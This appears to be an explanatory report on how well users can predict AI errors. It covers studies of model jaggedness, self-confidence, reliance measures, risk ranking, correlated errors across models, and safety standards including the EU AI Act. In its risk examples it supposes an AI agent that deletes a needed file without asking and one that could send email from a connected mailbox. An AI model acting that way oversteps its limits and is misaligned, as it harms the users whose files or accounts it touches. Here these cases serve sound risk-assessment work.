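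Users may tolerate strange errors if they can see the pattern. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five, but which diagrams the tool had got wrong made no significant difference. Errors on simple diagrams did, however, lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them more than errors on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the pattern was about equally easy to notice in both conditions, and that users may care more about how easily they can notice a pattern than about whether a tool fails in the way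 a person would.

### Whether newer models are easier to predict

Researchers call the uneven ability of AI systems "jagged", a word that comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* summarizes the experiment's finding that GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse on tasks the model did badly, even though these looked similar to tasks it did well.

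Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define jaggedness by comparison with people. A model is smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern, whatever its overall level. They express a model's result on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and use the standard deviation of those numbers as a jaggedness index. In a two-task illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition math and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above average in math and 0.47 above in visual reasoning, for a lower index of 0.91. Because it covers only two tasks, the illustration is weak evidence about whether models in general are getting smoother.

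A user also needs to know which questions of a given kind a model will get wrong, and recent evidence is mixed on whether these are the ones people find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed, and the researchers could find no single reason. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which models missed the words "loll" and "illicit" about 98 percent of the time, although more than 80 percent of people found them. Both words have doubled consonants, a pattern that a user could learn but would be unlikely to guess.

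People and models may be more alike in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people and 46 models on questions about cause and effect and found that they tended to make similar errors. Small changes in wording often led both to make mistakes.

A single answer is weaker evidence of what a model will do on similar prompts when the model is sensitive to wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires a model to succeed on all ten of a set of closely related prompts. For one type of instruction, GPT-5 scored 96 percent on the ordinary measure and 88 percent on the stricter one, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 83 and 40 percent. A user who saw Qwen3-32B follow one such instruction would have had little reason to expect it to follow all nine related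 versions.

The same request can succeed once and fail the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It makes sense for constant failure to score 1, because users can learn to avoid a task that always fails. Across 15 models released over about two years, overall reliability, which includes consistency, improved much less than accuracy.

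The time a task takes a person is a rough guide to whether an agent will complete it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports that GPT-4 completed half of the tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and that Anthropic's Mythos completed half of those that take 16 hours. Each model's success rate was 80 percent on tasks about a fifth as long. Someone who hears that Mythos can do 16-hour tasks should therefore expect it to succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about three hours.

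Length doesn't indicate what will go wrong. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practicing simple chess endgames. The models could write competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging, but would have checked that the app worked for practicing endgames.

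Users who expect a right answer will be correct more often with newer models, because the models are more accurate. But users may find it harder to learn where the remaining errors lie, since they see fewer of them. If errors are scattered at random, a user who checks 20 answers has about a 1 percent chance of finding no error when the model is wrong once in five answers, and an 82 percent chance when it is wrong once in a hundred. None of these studies repeats the survey by Vafa and colleagues with current models, so it is unclear whether people have become better at generalizing from what they see.

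### Whether models can forecast their own success

A model that could predict its own failures could warn its users. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models improved from one version to the next.

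Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 500 longer programming tasks and asked them after every step for a new estimate of their chance of success, expecting the estimates to improve as the work progressed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than after the first step, and models with extended reasoning did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their makers have since replaced.

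More recent models have a similar weakness in at least one setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. The models recognized the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success on them.

Looking at a model's answers to specific cases may help more than asking it how good it is at a type of task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable. But when models estimated the probability of an outcome in individual cases, they were often more accurate where their estimates were closer to 0 or 1. A user could therefore set aside the cases with estimates near 0.5, even though the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

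Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose them so that the model could complete about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as the series went on, and its profits rose mainly for that reason. It did not get better at predicting which contracts it could complete.

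## How to test whether users can predict a system

Models often can't reliably identify their own failures, so anyone who deploys one needs to know how well its users can predict those failures. Researchers have no standard way to measure this. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, the review of 88 studies, found that researchers pursued two different goals. Some tested whether people understood a particular system, while others collected people's everyday theories about a whole class of systems. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is, especially in research on explainable AI and driver assistance. Two studies can therefore both report that users have a good mental model even though one scored interviews and the other scored predictions.

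Sanchez and colleagues divide the methods into four groups. Researchers can interview users, have them think aloud or explain the system to someone else, give them questionnaires and prediction tests, or ask them to draw the system or sort cards. Someone approving a deployment mostly needs to know what users will predict and do, which narrows the choice of methods.

| What the user does | What it measures | What it misses |
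|---|---|---|
| Describes the system | Beliefs, including ones the tester didn't expect | Whether those beliefs lead to correct predictions |
| Estimates the chance that the system will be right | Calibration, and whether the user expects errors in the right places | What the system will do when it is wrong |
| Predicts the output on a new input | Simulatability | Whether the user would act on the prediction |
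| Accepts or checks outputs for points | Decisions at a given cost of error | The reasons for them, and decisions at other costs |
| Decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again | Reliance on right and wrong advice | Work in which users never form their own answer first |

### Asking users what they believe

Open questions can reveal beliefs that a tester wouldn't think to ask about. For example, a programmer may believe that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore. An interviewer who asks what the agent can see might discover this belief, which a test of the agent's accuracy would miss.

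Users' descriptions of how a system behaves are weaker evidence of what they will predict, because people can use a pattern without being able to put it into words, and they can describe a sensible rule that they don't follow.

Some surveys measure how well users feel they can predict a system. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire for this, starting from what 40 online workers said it meant to them to understand or predict an AI system. Measuring this feeling can't replace testing users' actual predictions, but it is worth doing alongside those tests because a user who feels sure and is wrong has little reason to check.

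Trust surveys test less directly whether users can predict a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its advice, and accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. Even if the correlation were perfect, a deployer would learn from the survey how often people follow advice, but not whether they follow it when they should.

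### Asking for a probability

A tester can score a user's stated probability against what the system does. If a user states a probability b that an output is right, and y is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, a common penalty is (b − y)². Users who want the lowest average penalty do best by stating the probability they really believe.

A user who says "80 percent" every time about a system that is right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which outputs are wrong. So the tester also has to compare the user's estimates for outputs that turned out right with those for outputs that were wrong.

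*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* used estimates of this kind. 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of another person or an AI, and they earned a bonus for better estimates of the other's score. Participants who received no feedback estimated that the AI got 3.0 more answers right per set than they did, and that another person got 0.8 more. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but did not reach the true scores.

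The researchers analyzed these estimates with an item-response model, a method from educational testing. In a school test, a pupil's score depends on the pupil's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. Here the same equation describes a belief:

θ = a − d,

where a is the ability that a participant attributes to the AI, d is how hard the participant thinks the questions are for it, and a higher θ means a higher expected score. A low estimate can come from thinking that the AI is weak or that the questions are hard, and with many participants and question sets the model can separate the two.

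The researchers also used the model to test whether people think of an AI as having one general ability or several. They fitted a version for each view and checked both against estimates they had held back. The version with a separate ability for each topic gave those estimates a typical probability of about 18 percent, compared with 16 percent for the version with one ability and 8 percent for blind guessing. So participants did distinguish between topics, though the small difference fits the earlier finding that they expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at others.

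An estimate for a whole set also doesn't show whether a participant can predict individual results. A participant who correctly says that the AI will get nine out of twelve right may be wrong about which three it will fail.

### Asking what the system will do

In a simulatability test, participants predict the system's output. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants see a question, a language model's answer and a follow-up yes-or-no question. They guess how the model will answer the follow-up, rate their confidence and explain in writing how they reached their guess. In a second phase, they also see an explanation of the model's reasoning, so the researchers can compare predictions made with and without it.

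The researchers tell participants to guess the model's answer even when they think it is wrong. Otherwise the test could measure whether participants know the correct answers, not whether they can predict the model. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, someone who ignores it and gives the correct answers will match 90 percent of its outputs. The cases the model gets wrong are the informative ones, so a tester needs plenty of them and should report the results on them separately.

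An explanation may improve participants' predictions in the second phase only by giving the answer away. Participants may also do better because they have had longer to think, which a tester can check by giving some of them a second attempt without an explanation.

A language model may answer the same question differently on another run, so one output is not always a fair test of a prediction. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) includes forecasts of consistency across repeated runs and sensitivity to changes in the input. A tester could adapt this for an agent by describing a folder and an instruction, then asking users in how many of ten runs the agent would delete something without checking first.

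### Putting a price on mistakes

A game with payoffs shows how users act on their predictions. The assembly-line game did this for a system that gave yes-or-no recommendations. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to translation, where an output can be flawed but still good enough.

The 45 participants, all online workers, each worked through 16 passages of spoken French. Whisper, a speech model, had translated every sentence into English. For each sentence, participants could accept Whisper's translation or request a professional one. A separate language model then used the finished English passage to answer a multiple-choice question, so participants couldn't fall back on their own knowledge of the subject. This model answered all 16 questions correctly when given professional translations,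 but failed on 11 when given Whisper's.

A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence requested. In a passage of four sentences, one request cut the reward to 9, two cut it to 6, and four cut it to 0. Participants who missed the sentence with the critical error lost 6 points.

Suppose a participant doubts one of four sentences and is sure of the other three. Requesting the doubtful sentence earns 9 points for certain, while accepting it earns 12 points if it is good enough and loses 6 if it isn't. In the formula for the acceptance threshold, G is 12, L is 6 and V is 9, so the participant should accept the sentence only if it is at least (6 + 9) / (12 + 6), or 83 percent, likely to be good enough.

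Han and colleagues' main measure was simple regret, the highest possible reward for a passage minus the reward the participant earned.

| Participant's requests | Reward, one critical error | Regret | Reward, no critical error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Only the faulty sentence | 9 | 0 | – | – |
| Only one sound sentence | −6 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 9 | 0 | 12 |

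Regret rises when a participant misses an error or pays for a translation that wasn't needed, so participants can't bring it to zero just by becoming more suspicious of everything.

Participants averaged 45 points over the session. If every passage had four sentences and at most one critical error, a perfect player would have earned 159. A player who requested one sentence at random each time would have earned about 20, one who requested everything 0, and one who accepted everything −6. Participants could therefore predict some of the errors, but they were far from knowing where the system failed.

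Participants improved with practice. On average, their rewards rose and their regret fell during the session, but this depended on how well they knew French. Han and colleagues sorted them into three groups by their own ratings of their French, corrected by a test in which they judged translations. The intermediate group improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the start. Among the 13 people with basic French, regret rose. They requested more and more sentences to avoid the penalty, so they relied on the system less but didn't get better at predicting it.

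Participants learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural translations, and from errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. In their notes, they most often mentioned unnaturally literal translations. They had little to learn about rare words and names, because people with basic or intermediate French handled these comparatively well from the start. Participants did worst on topic-related errors, even though topic would have been a useful cue. Most of the failures were in passages about sports, and most of the good translations were about science.

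Han and colleagues also compared two aids. A third of the participants saw a transcript of the speech, made by the model that translated it. Another third saw highlights on the parts of the translation that an automatic checker marked as wrong. The rest had no aid.

| Aid | Score, basic French | Score, intermediate | Score, fluent | Score, all | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
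| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

People with highlights often requested whatever the checker had marked. This led to the most correct answers, but they wasted points on errors that didn't affect the question. A transcript doesn't point to the error, so participants had to work out where the translation had gone wrong. Those who knew some French could trace a strange sentence to a misheard word and watch for the same problem later. Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts helped people build a mental model, while highlights encouraged overreliance.

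That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each combination of aid and proficiency had only four to seven people, and the large gain from transcripts among intermediate speakers comes from comparing six people with five. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts, possibly because they listened less carefully. The transcript group also had fewer people with basic French than the group without an aid. Weighting the three proficiency levels equally reduces its overall lead from 2.9 points to 1.4. Because the aids stayed on the screen throughout, the study can't show whether using them would have helped anyone predict errors after they were removed.

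The ranking also depends on the scoring. If the penalty for a missed error had been 16 points and everyone had behaved the same way, the group with highlights would have overtaken the group with no aid. It would have overtaken the transcript group only at a penalty of about 41 points. Where a mistranslation could injure someone, highlights might be the better aid even if users learn little from them. But a real product's highlights would probably be less accurate, because the checker in the study had access to a correct English version.

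### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Studies of reliance usually have people make a decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found this design in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed, but no agreement on what to call the results. When someone starts out wrong, gets correct advice and takes it, one school of researchers calls this "appropriate reliance", another "correct AI reliance" and a third "beneficial over-reliance".

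The simplest measures of reliance don't account for whether the AI's advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, Ibrahim and colleagues describe the weight of advice, which measures how far people shift their answer toward the AI's. All three can rise because people have learned when the AI is right or because they accept its answers without thinking.

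*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures of reliance that account for whether the person and the AI were right. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people take the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

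Suppose a hospital gives its doctors the records of 200 past patients and asks which patients came back. The doctors answer, see the AI's prediction and answer again.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

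Relative AI reliance is 24/40, or 60 percent, and relative self-reliance is 21/30, or 70 percent. The doctors' accuracy rises from 70 to 77.5 percent, slightly above the AI's 75 percent.

These measures leave out cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the AI had any influence in them. A simpler measure of over-reliance is the share of all wrong advice that ends up as the final answer. That would be 29 out of 50, or 58 percent, but it would include 20 cases in which the doctor had already made the same mistake alone.

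Now suppose the hospital adds a warning that the AI can make mistakes, and repeats the test with similar doctors and the same first answers. They resist wrong advice in 24 of the 30 cases and take correct advice in 18 of the 40. Relative self-reliance has risen to 80 percent, but relative AI reliance has fallen to 45 percent and final accuracy to 76 percent. The warning would look like a success if the hospital measured only self-reliance.

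The doctors with the warning were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Without the warning, doctors switched to the AI's answer in 60 percent of disagreements when it was right and 30 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 30 points. With the warning, doctors switched in 45 percent and 20 percent, a gap of 25 points. For two-choice questions, this gap equals relative AI reliance plus relative self-reliance, minus 1. It is zero for people who switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong.

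The same arithmetic changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent and relative self-reliance 71.9 percent. This means people switched to right advice in 29.6 percent of cases and to wrong advice in 28.1 percent. They were barely distinguishing the two, although the researchers read the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgment, the gap between the two switching rates grew from 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance given the errors in the four rates. The average trust rating hardly changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7.

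Testers should report both how often people take correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because a change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people took correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind a decision. But people shown examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation.

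A single overall score can hide this kind of trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often can raise the overall score.

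Reliance is still only indirect evidence that users can predict a system. A doctor may reject wrong advice because she knows the patient, without knowing where the system tends to fail. Asking people to answer before they see the system's advice also changes the task, since they may then defend their first answer. Many users of chatbots and agents never produce their own answer to compare with the system's.

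### Watching how users work

For open-ended work, a tester can plant errors in the system's output and count how many remain in the user's finished work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 77 participants from two universities this way. Participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 false details in the summary and 20 in the travel advice. They also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, and looked for patterns associated with over-reliance.

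When planning the trip, participants who over-relied on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. In the ranking task, participants who over-relied went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. None of the groups with high over-reliance typically started by reading the task. However, some participants hesitated for a long time and questioned the chatbot, but still accepted its wrong answer.

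Logs like these could help a deployer decide whom to warn after release, when nobody knows the correct answer to most requests. But pasting a whole paragraph is efficient if the paragraph is right. Liu and colleagues studied only a chatbot with planted errors, so pasting may be harmless with a more reliable one. Some patterns also came from very few people, such as the long hesitation, which appeared in nine. A deployer would first have to check the patterns against planted errors in its own tasks.

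### A test for a deployer

A hospital or company can start by interviewing a few users to find beliefs about the system worth testing. It can then give a larger group a set of cases and ask them what the system will do and how likely the system is to be right. It can also let them accept or check each output, with rewards and penalties in proportion to the real consequences.

Most cases should come from ordinary use, but a random sample will usually miss rare failures. An error that occurs once in a thousand cases has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 200. The tester has to add rare but severe failures, either by taking them from incident reports or by constructing them, and report their results separately.

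Adding errors makes the system look worse than it is. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86 percent accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. The tester can adjust the results to match the ordinary error rate. If users accept 40 percent of the wrong outputs in the test, and 5 percent of outputs are wrong in ordinary use, they would accept a wrong output in about 2 percent of cases. The true figure may be higher, because people may check less carefully when errors are rare. Withholding feedback during the test, as Schemmer and colleagues did, makes it harder for participants to learn the artificial error rate.

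The results need baselines. Users' predictions should be more accurate than assuming the system is always right, and their payoffs should be higher than if they had accepted everything or checked everything. A test of a warning or a training course also needs a group that didn't get it.

Small samples are useful for finding problems but not for comparing designs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in relative AI reliance from 60 to 70 percent, a tester needs about 350 relevant decisions in each group. In the hospital example, only a fifth of cases were relevant, so a doctor who judges 16 patients contributes about three relevant decisions. The tester would therefore need roughly 110 doctors per group, and more if some doctors consistently trust the AI more than others do. Even if none of 60 users accepts a dangerous output, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 5 percent.

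Few hospitals can recruit that many doctors for a test, so testers may use students or online workers instead. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers. These participants can help a tester find confusing instructions, but they lack the knowledge a professional would use to catch an error, and they don't face the time pressure and responsibility that affect whether a professional looks for one. A smaller test with the real users is better evidence for a deployment decision, provided the tester reports how uncertain the results are.

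Using a language model in place of users costs even less. But a model that simulates a user may share knowledge and blind spots with the model under test, so it may predict outputs that would surprise a person or miss errors that a person would notice. The BERT model that Vafa and colleagues used imitated people's reactions, but only after training on thousands of human judgments. A tester who uses a simulated user should first compare its predictions with real users' predictions on the same cases.

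The tester should repeat the test after some weeks of ordinary use, because users' expectations change with experience, and again whenever the system changes. In the trivia experiment, estimates were still changing quickly after 48 questions, so a test on the first day may not reflect what users expect a month later. Each round should use new cases so that users can't rely on remembering which ones the system got wrong.

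## How to decide which wrong expectations to deal with first

Testing users' predictions will usually reveal more wrong expectations than a deployer can correct at once. Engineers have the same problem with faults in machines, and they sometimes handle it by listing the ways a component can fail and ranking them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this method to AI, rating each failure by how severe it is, how often it occurs and how likely someone is to detect it. Car makers use similar factors: severity, exposure and controllability (*Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, 2026).

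A deployer can rank wrong expectations in much the same way. The first step is to write down what users expect the system to do, drawing on interviews and prediction tests. Next to each expectation goes what the system actually does, according to test results, incident reports and a list of the tools and files it can reach. Wherever the two differ there is a gap, and the average yearly loss from it is

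n × p × q × C,

where n is the number of times a year that users rely on the expectation, p is the probability that the system behaves differently, q is the probability that nobody catches this in time, and C is the cost when nobody does.

The probability p is not the system's error rate. If users know that a system misreads handwriting and always check those pages, its errors there don't create a gap. Estimating harm in money or injuries also helps, since a scale from 1 to 10 can't show that one mistake does a thousand times as much harm as another.

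### Two gaps compared

Suppose a company's 50 employees use an AI agent to summarize meetings and tidy shared folders. They expect each summary to include every task agreed in the meeting, and they expect the agent to ask before permanently deleting a file that someone needs. Both expectations are sometimes wrong. The figures below are invented.

| | Summary leaves out a task | Agent deletes a needed file without asking |
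|---|---|---|
| Uses per year (n) | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Probability per use (p) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability that nobody catches it (q) | 40% | 90% without backups, 2% with them |
| Cost if nobody catches it (C) | $30 | $50,000 |
| Average yearly loss | $6,000 | $90,000 without backups, $2,000 with them |

The summaries should come first if there are backups. Otherwise the deletions should, even though employees will see only two deletions a year and about 500 faulty summaries. The order changes when q for deletions is 6 percent, because 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.06 × $50,000 is $6,000.

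The company can therefore deal with the more dangerous gap without changing what anyone believes. If backups cost $10,000 a year, they save $88,000 in losses, which is probably more than a training course on the agent's habits would save. After adding the backups, the company should rank the gaps again.

An average can hide a loss that the company couldn't survive. Even with backups, the company would lose $50,000 about once in 25 years, and a small firm may reasonably care more about that than about $6,000 worth of forgotten tasks every year.

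The chance that users miss an error, q, also depends on the expectation itself. Users watch an agent less when they trust it to ask before acting, so q is highest where they are most confident. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points to other influences on whether people detect and contain a failure, including unclear rules about whom to tell. The best way to estimate q is to plant errors in ordinary work.

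### Expecting too little

Users can also lose by expecting too little of a system. Suppose the same employees check 3,000 expense claims a year by hand because they assume the agent can't do it. If using the agent would save $5 per claim, after allowing for checks and occasional errors, this belief costs the company $15,000 a year. That is more than the faulty summaries cost, but no incident report will show it because nothing goes wrong. The deployer has to try the system on work that users don't give it to find such gaps.

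An ability that the user doesn't suspect is more dangerous, because the user doesn't guard against it, as with the programmer and the files listed in .gitignore. Similarly, an employee might connect an agent to a mailbox so it can find a receipt, without realizing that the agent can also send messages. The same formula applies, with p as the probability that the agent uses the ability in a way the user would have prevented.

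Even open interviews can miss these gaps, because people rarely mention an ability that hasn't occurred to them. An interviewer can instead go through the agent's permissions and ask about each one, for example, "Could the agent send an email from this account?"

### Why experience does not reveal rare failures

Each of the 50 employees asks the agent to tidy a folder about 40 times a year. If it deletes a needed file once in 1,000 requests, about 48 of them will lose nothing that year. Even someone among them who learns perfectly from experience will have seen no sign of a problem. The longer people go without losing a file, the less they may watch the agent, which raises q while p stays the same.

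There is a simple way to work out how much a clean record proves. If a system fails at a rate r and its uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1 in 100, and a system that fails once in 100 uses would complete 300 without a failure about 5 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 clean runs, which would take one employee in the example 75 years.

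A run counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If a deleted file would go unnoticed until the yearly audit, 300 apparently successful runs before then prove very little. The runs must also resemble future use and come from the same version of the system.

The 3/n rule covers a failure that someone has already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next use will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen. A tester can check this bound after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95 percent bound isn't reliable when used this way, because each check is another chance for it to be too low by luck.

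They tried the method on records of 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified the failures. They grouped the failures into 538 types and then drew sessions at random. At the start, the chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure was about 15 percent. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10 percent. The result depends on how finely one divides the failures, and a company that cared only about a few broad types would need fewer sessions. Still, most deployers will never run 3,000 carefully labeled tests, so they should assume that their list of gaps is incomplete.

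### When many users share one model

If all 50 employees use the same model, they may all run into the same error at once. This can change when losses occur without changing the average loss. An average of two deletions a year could mean two separate accidents in a typical year, or 50 on a single day once every 25 years. Staff who can easily restore two files may not manage 50 in one afternoon, so q and C may both be higher when errors coincide.

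A clean record is also less informative when errors coincide. In the second pattern, the company would see no deletions in 24 years out of 25. Its 2,000 requests a year are not independent trials, so dividing 3 by the number of requests would give a bound that is much too low.

People who use the same model also lose a way of catching its mistakes, because a colleague who asks it for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer. Switching to another company's model only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made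 more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Random picking is a low baseline for judging how often models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and mistakes in the answer key would make good models look wrong together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, and that models can agree just because they all find the same questions hard. But this matters less to a deployer than to a researcher, because two models that give the same wrong answer are poor checks on each other, whatever the reason.

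*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But each error was the model's forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for every model, so two forecasters who always said about 50 percent would have highly correlated errors without sharing any flaw.

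Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by employers that rely on language models. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job description, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with roughly 0.3 percent if each firm had picked its interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. But if the models all misjudge an applicant in the same way, applying to other firms that use them won't help, and no firm would see the pattern in its own records.

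A deployer can account for this by adding a column to the ranking for how many people a single error could affect at once. Gaps with a high number deserve a check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as a backup or a person who works from the original documents.

### What safety standards and EU law require

Safety engineers already treat some wrong expectations as the manufacturer's responsibility. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when nothing in a car is broken. ISO lists "divergent human expectations" among the possible causes and considers it essential to safety that users properly understand the system. One of its examples is mode confusion, in which a user is wrong about which state an automated system is in, and so about who is in control. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes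 deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

Another of ISO's examples shows how to break q into parts. A car steers itself on the highway while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. For an accident to happen, the car has to take a wrong path, the driver has to be inattentive, and the camera has to fail to detect it. An analyst can multiply the three probabilities only if the events are independent. If low sun can interfere with both the road sensors and the driver camera, the product will be too low.

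Manufacturers of medical devices, including medical software, follow ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The standard describes risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. Manufacturers must also document reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the standard, as quoted by the Johner Institute, defines as use that the manufacturer didn't intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A doctor who stops checking a system that has been right for months is behaving predictably, so the manufacturer can't dismiss the resulting harm as the doctor's mistake.

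The European Union's AI Act contains similar duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to estimate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 13 requires instructions for use that include the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and foreseeable misuse that could endanger people. When appropriate, the instructions must also include how well the system performs for particular groups. A hospital could then learn which patients make up the 5 percent that its system gets wrong.

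Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations, to override or stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article doesn't mention the opposite tendency, relying on a system too little, though the duty to explain a system's capacities should cover abilities that users don't suspect.

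Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since a doctor can know that people trust computers too readily and still not know which predictions are wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for putting the duty to promote this awareness mainly on providers, because that neglects design and context of use as causes of the bias. It also describes the duty as hard to enforce.

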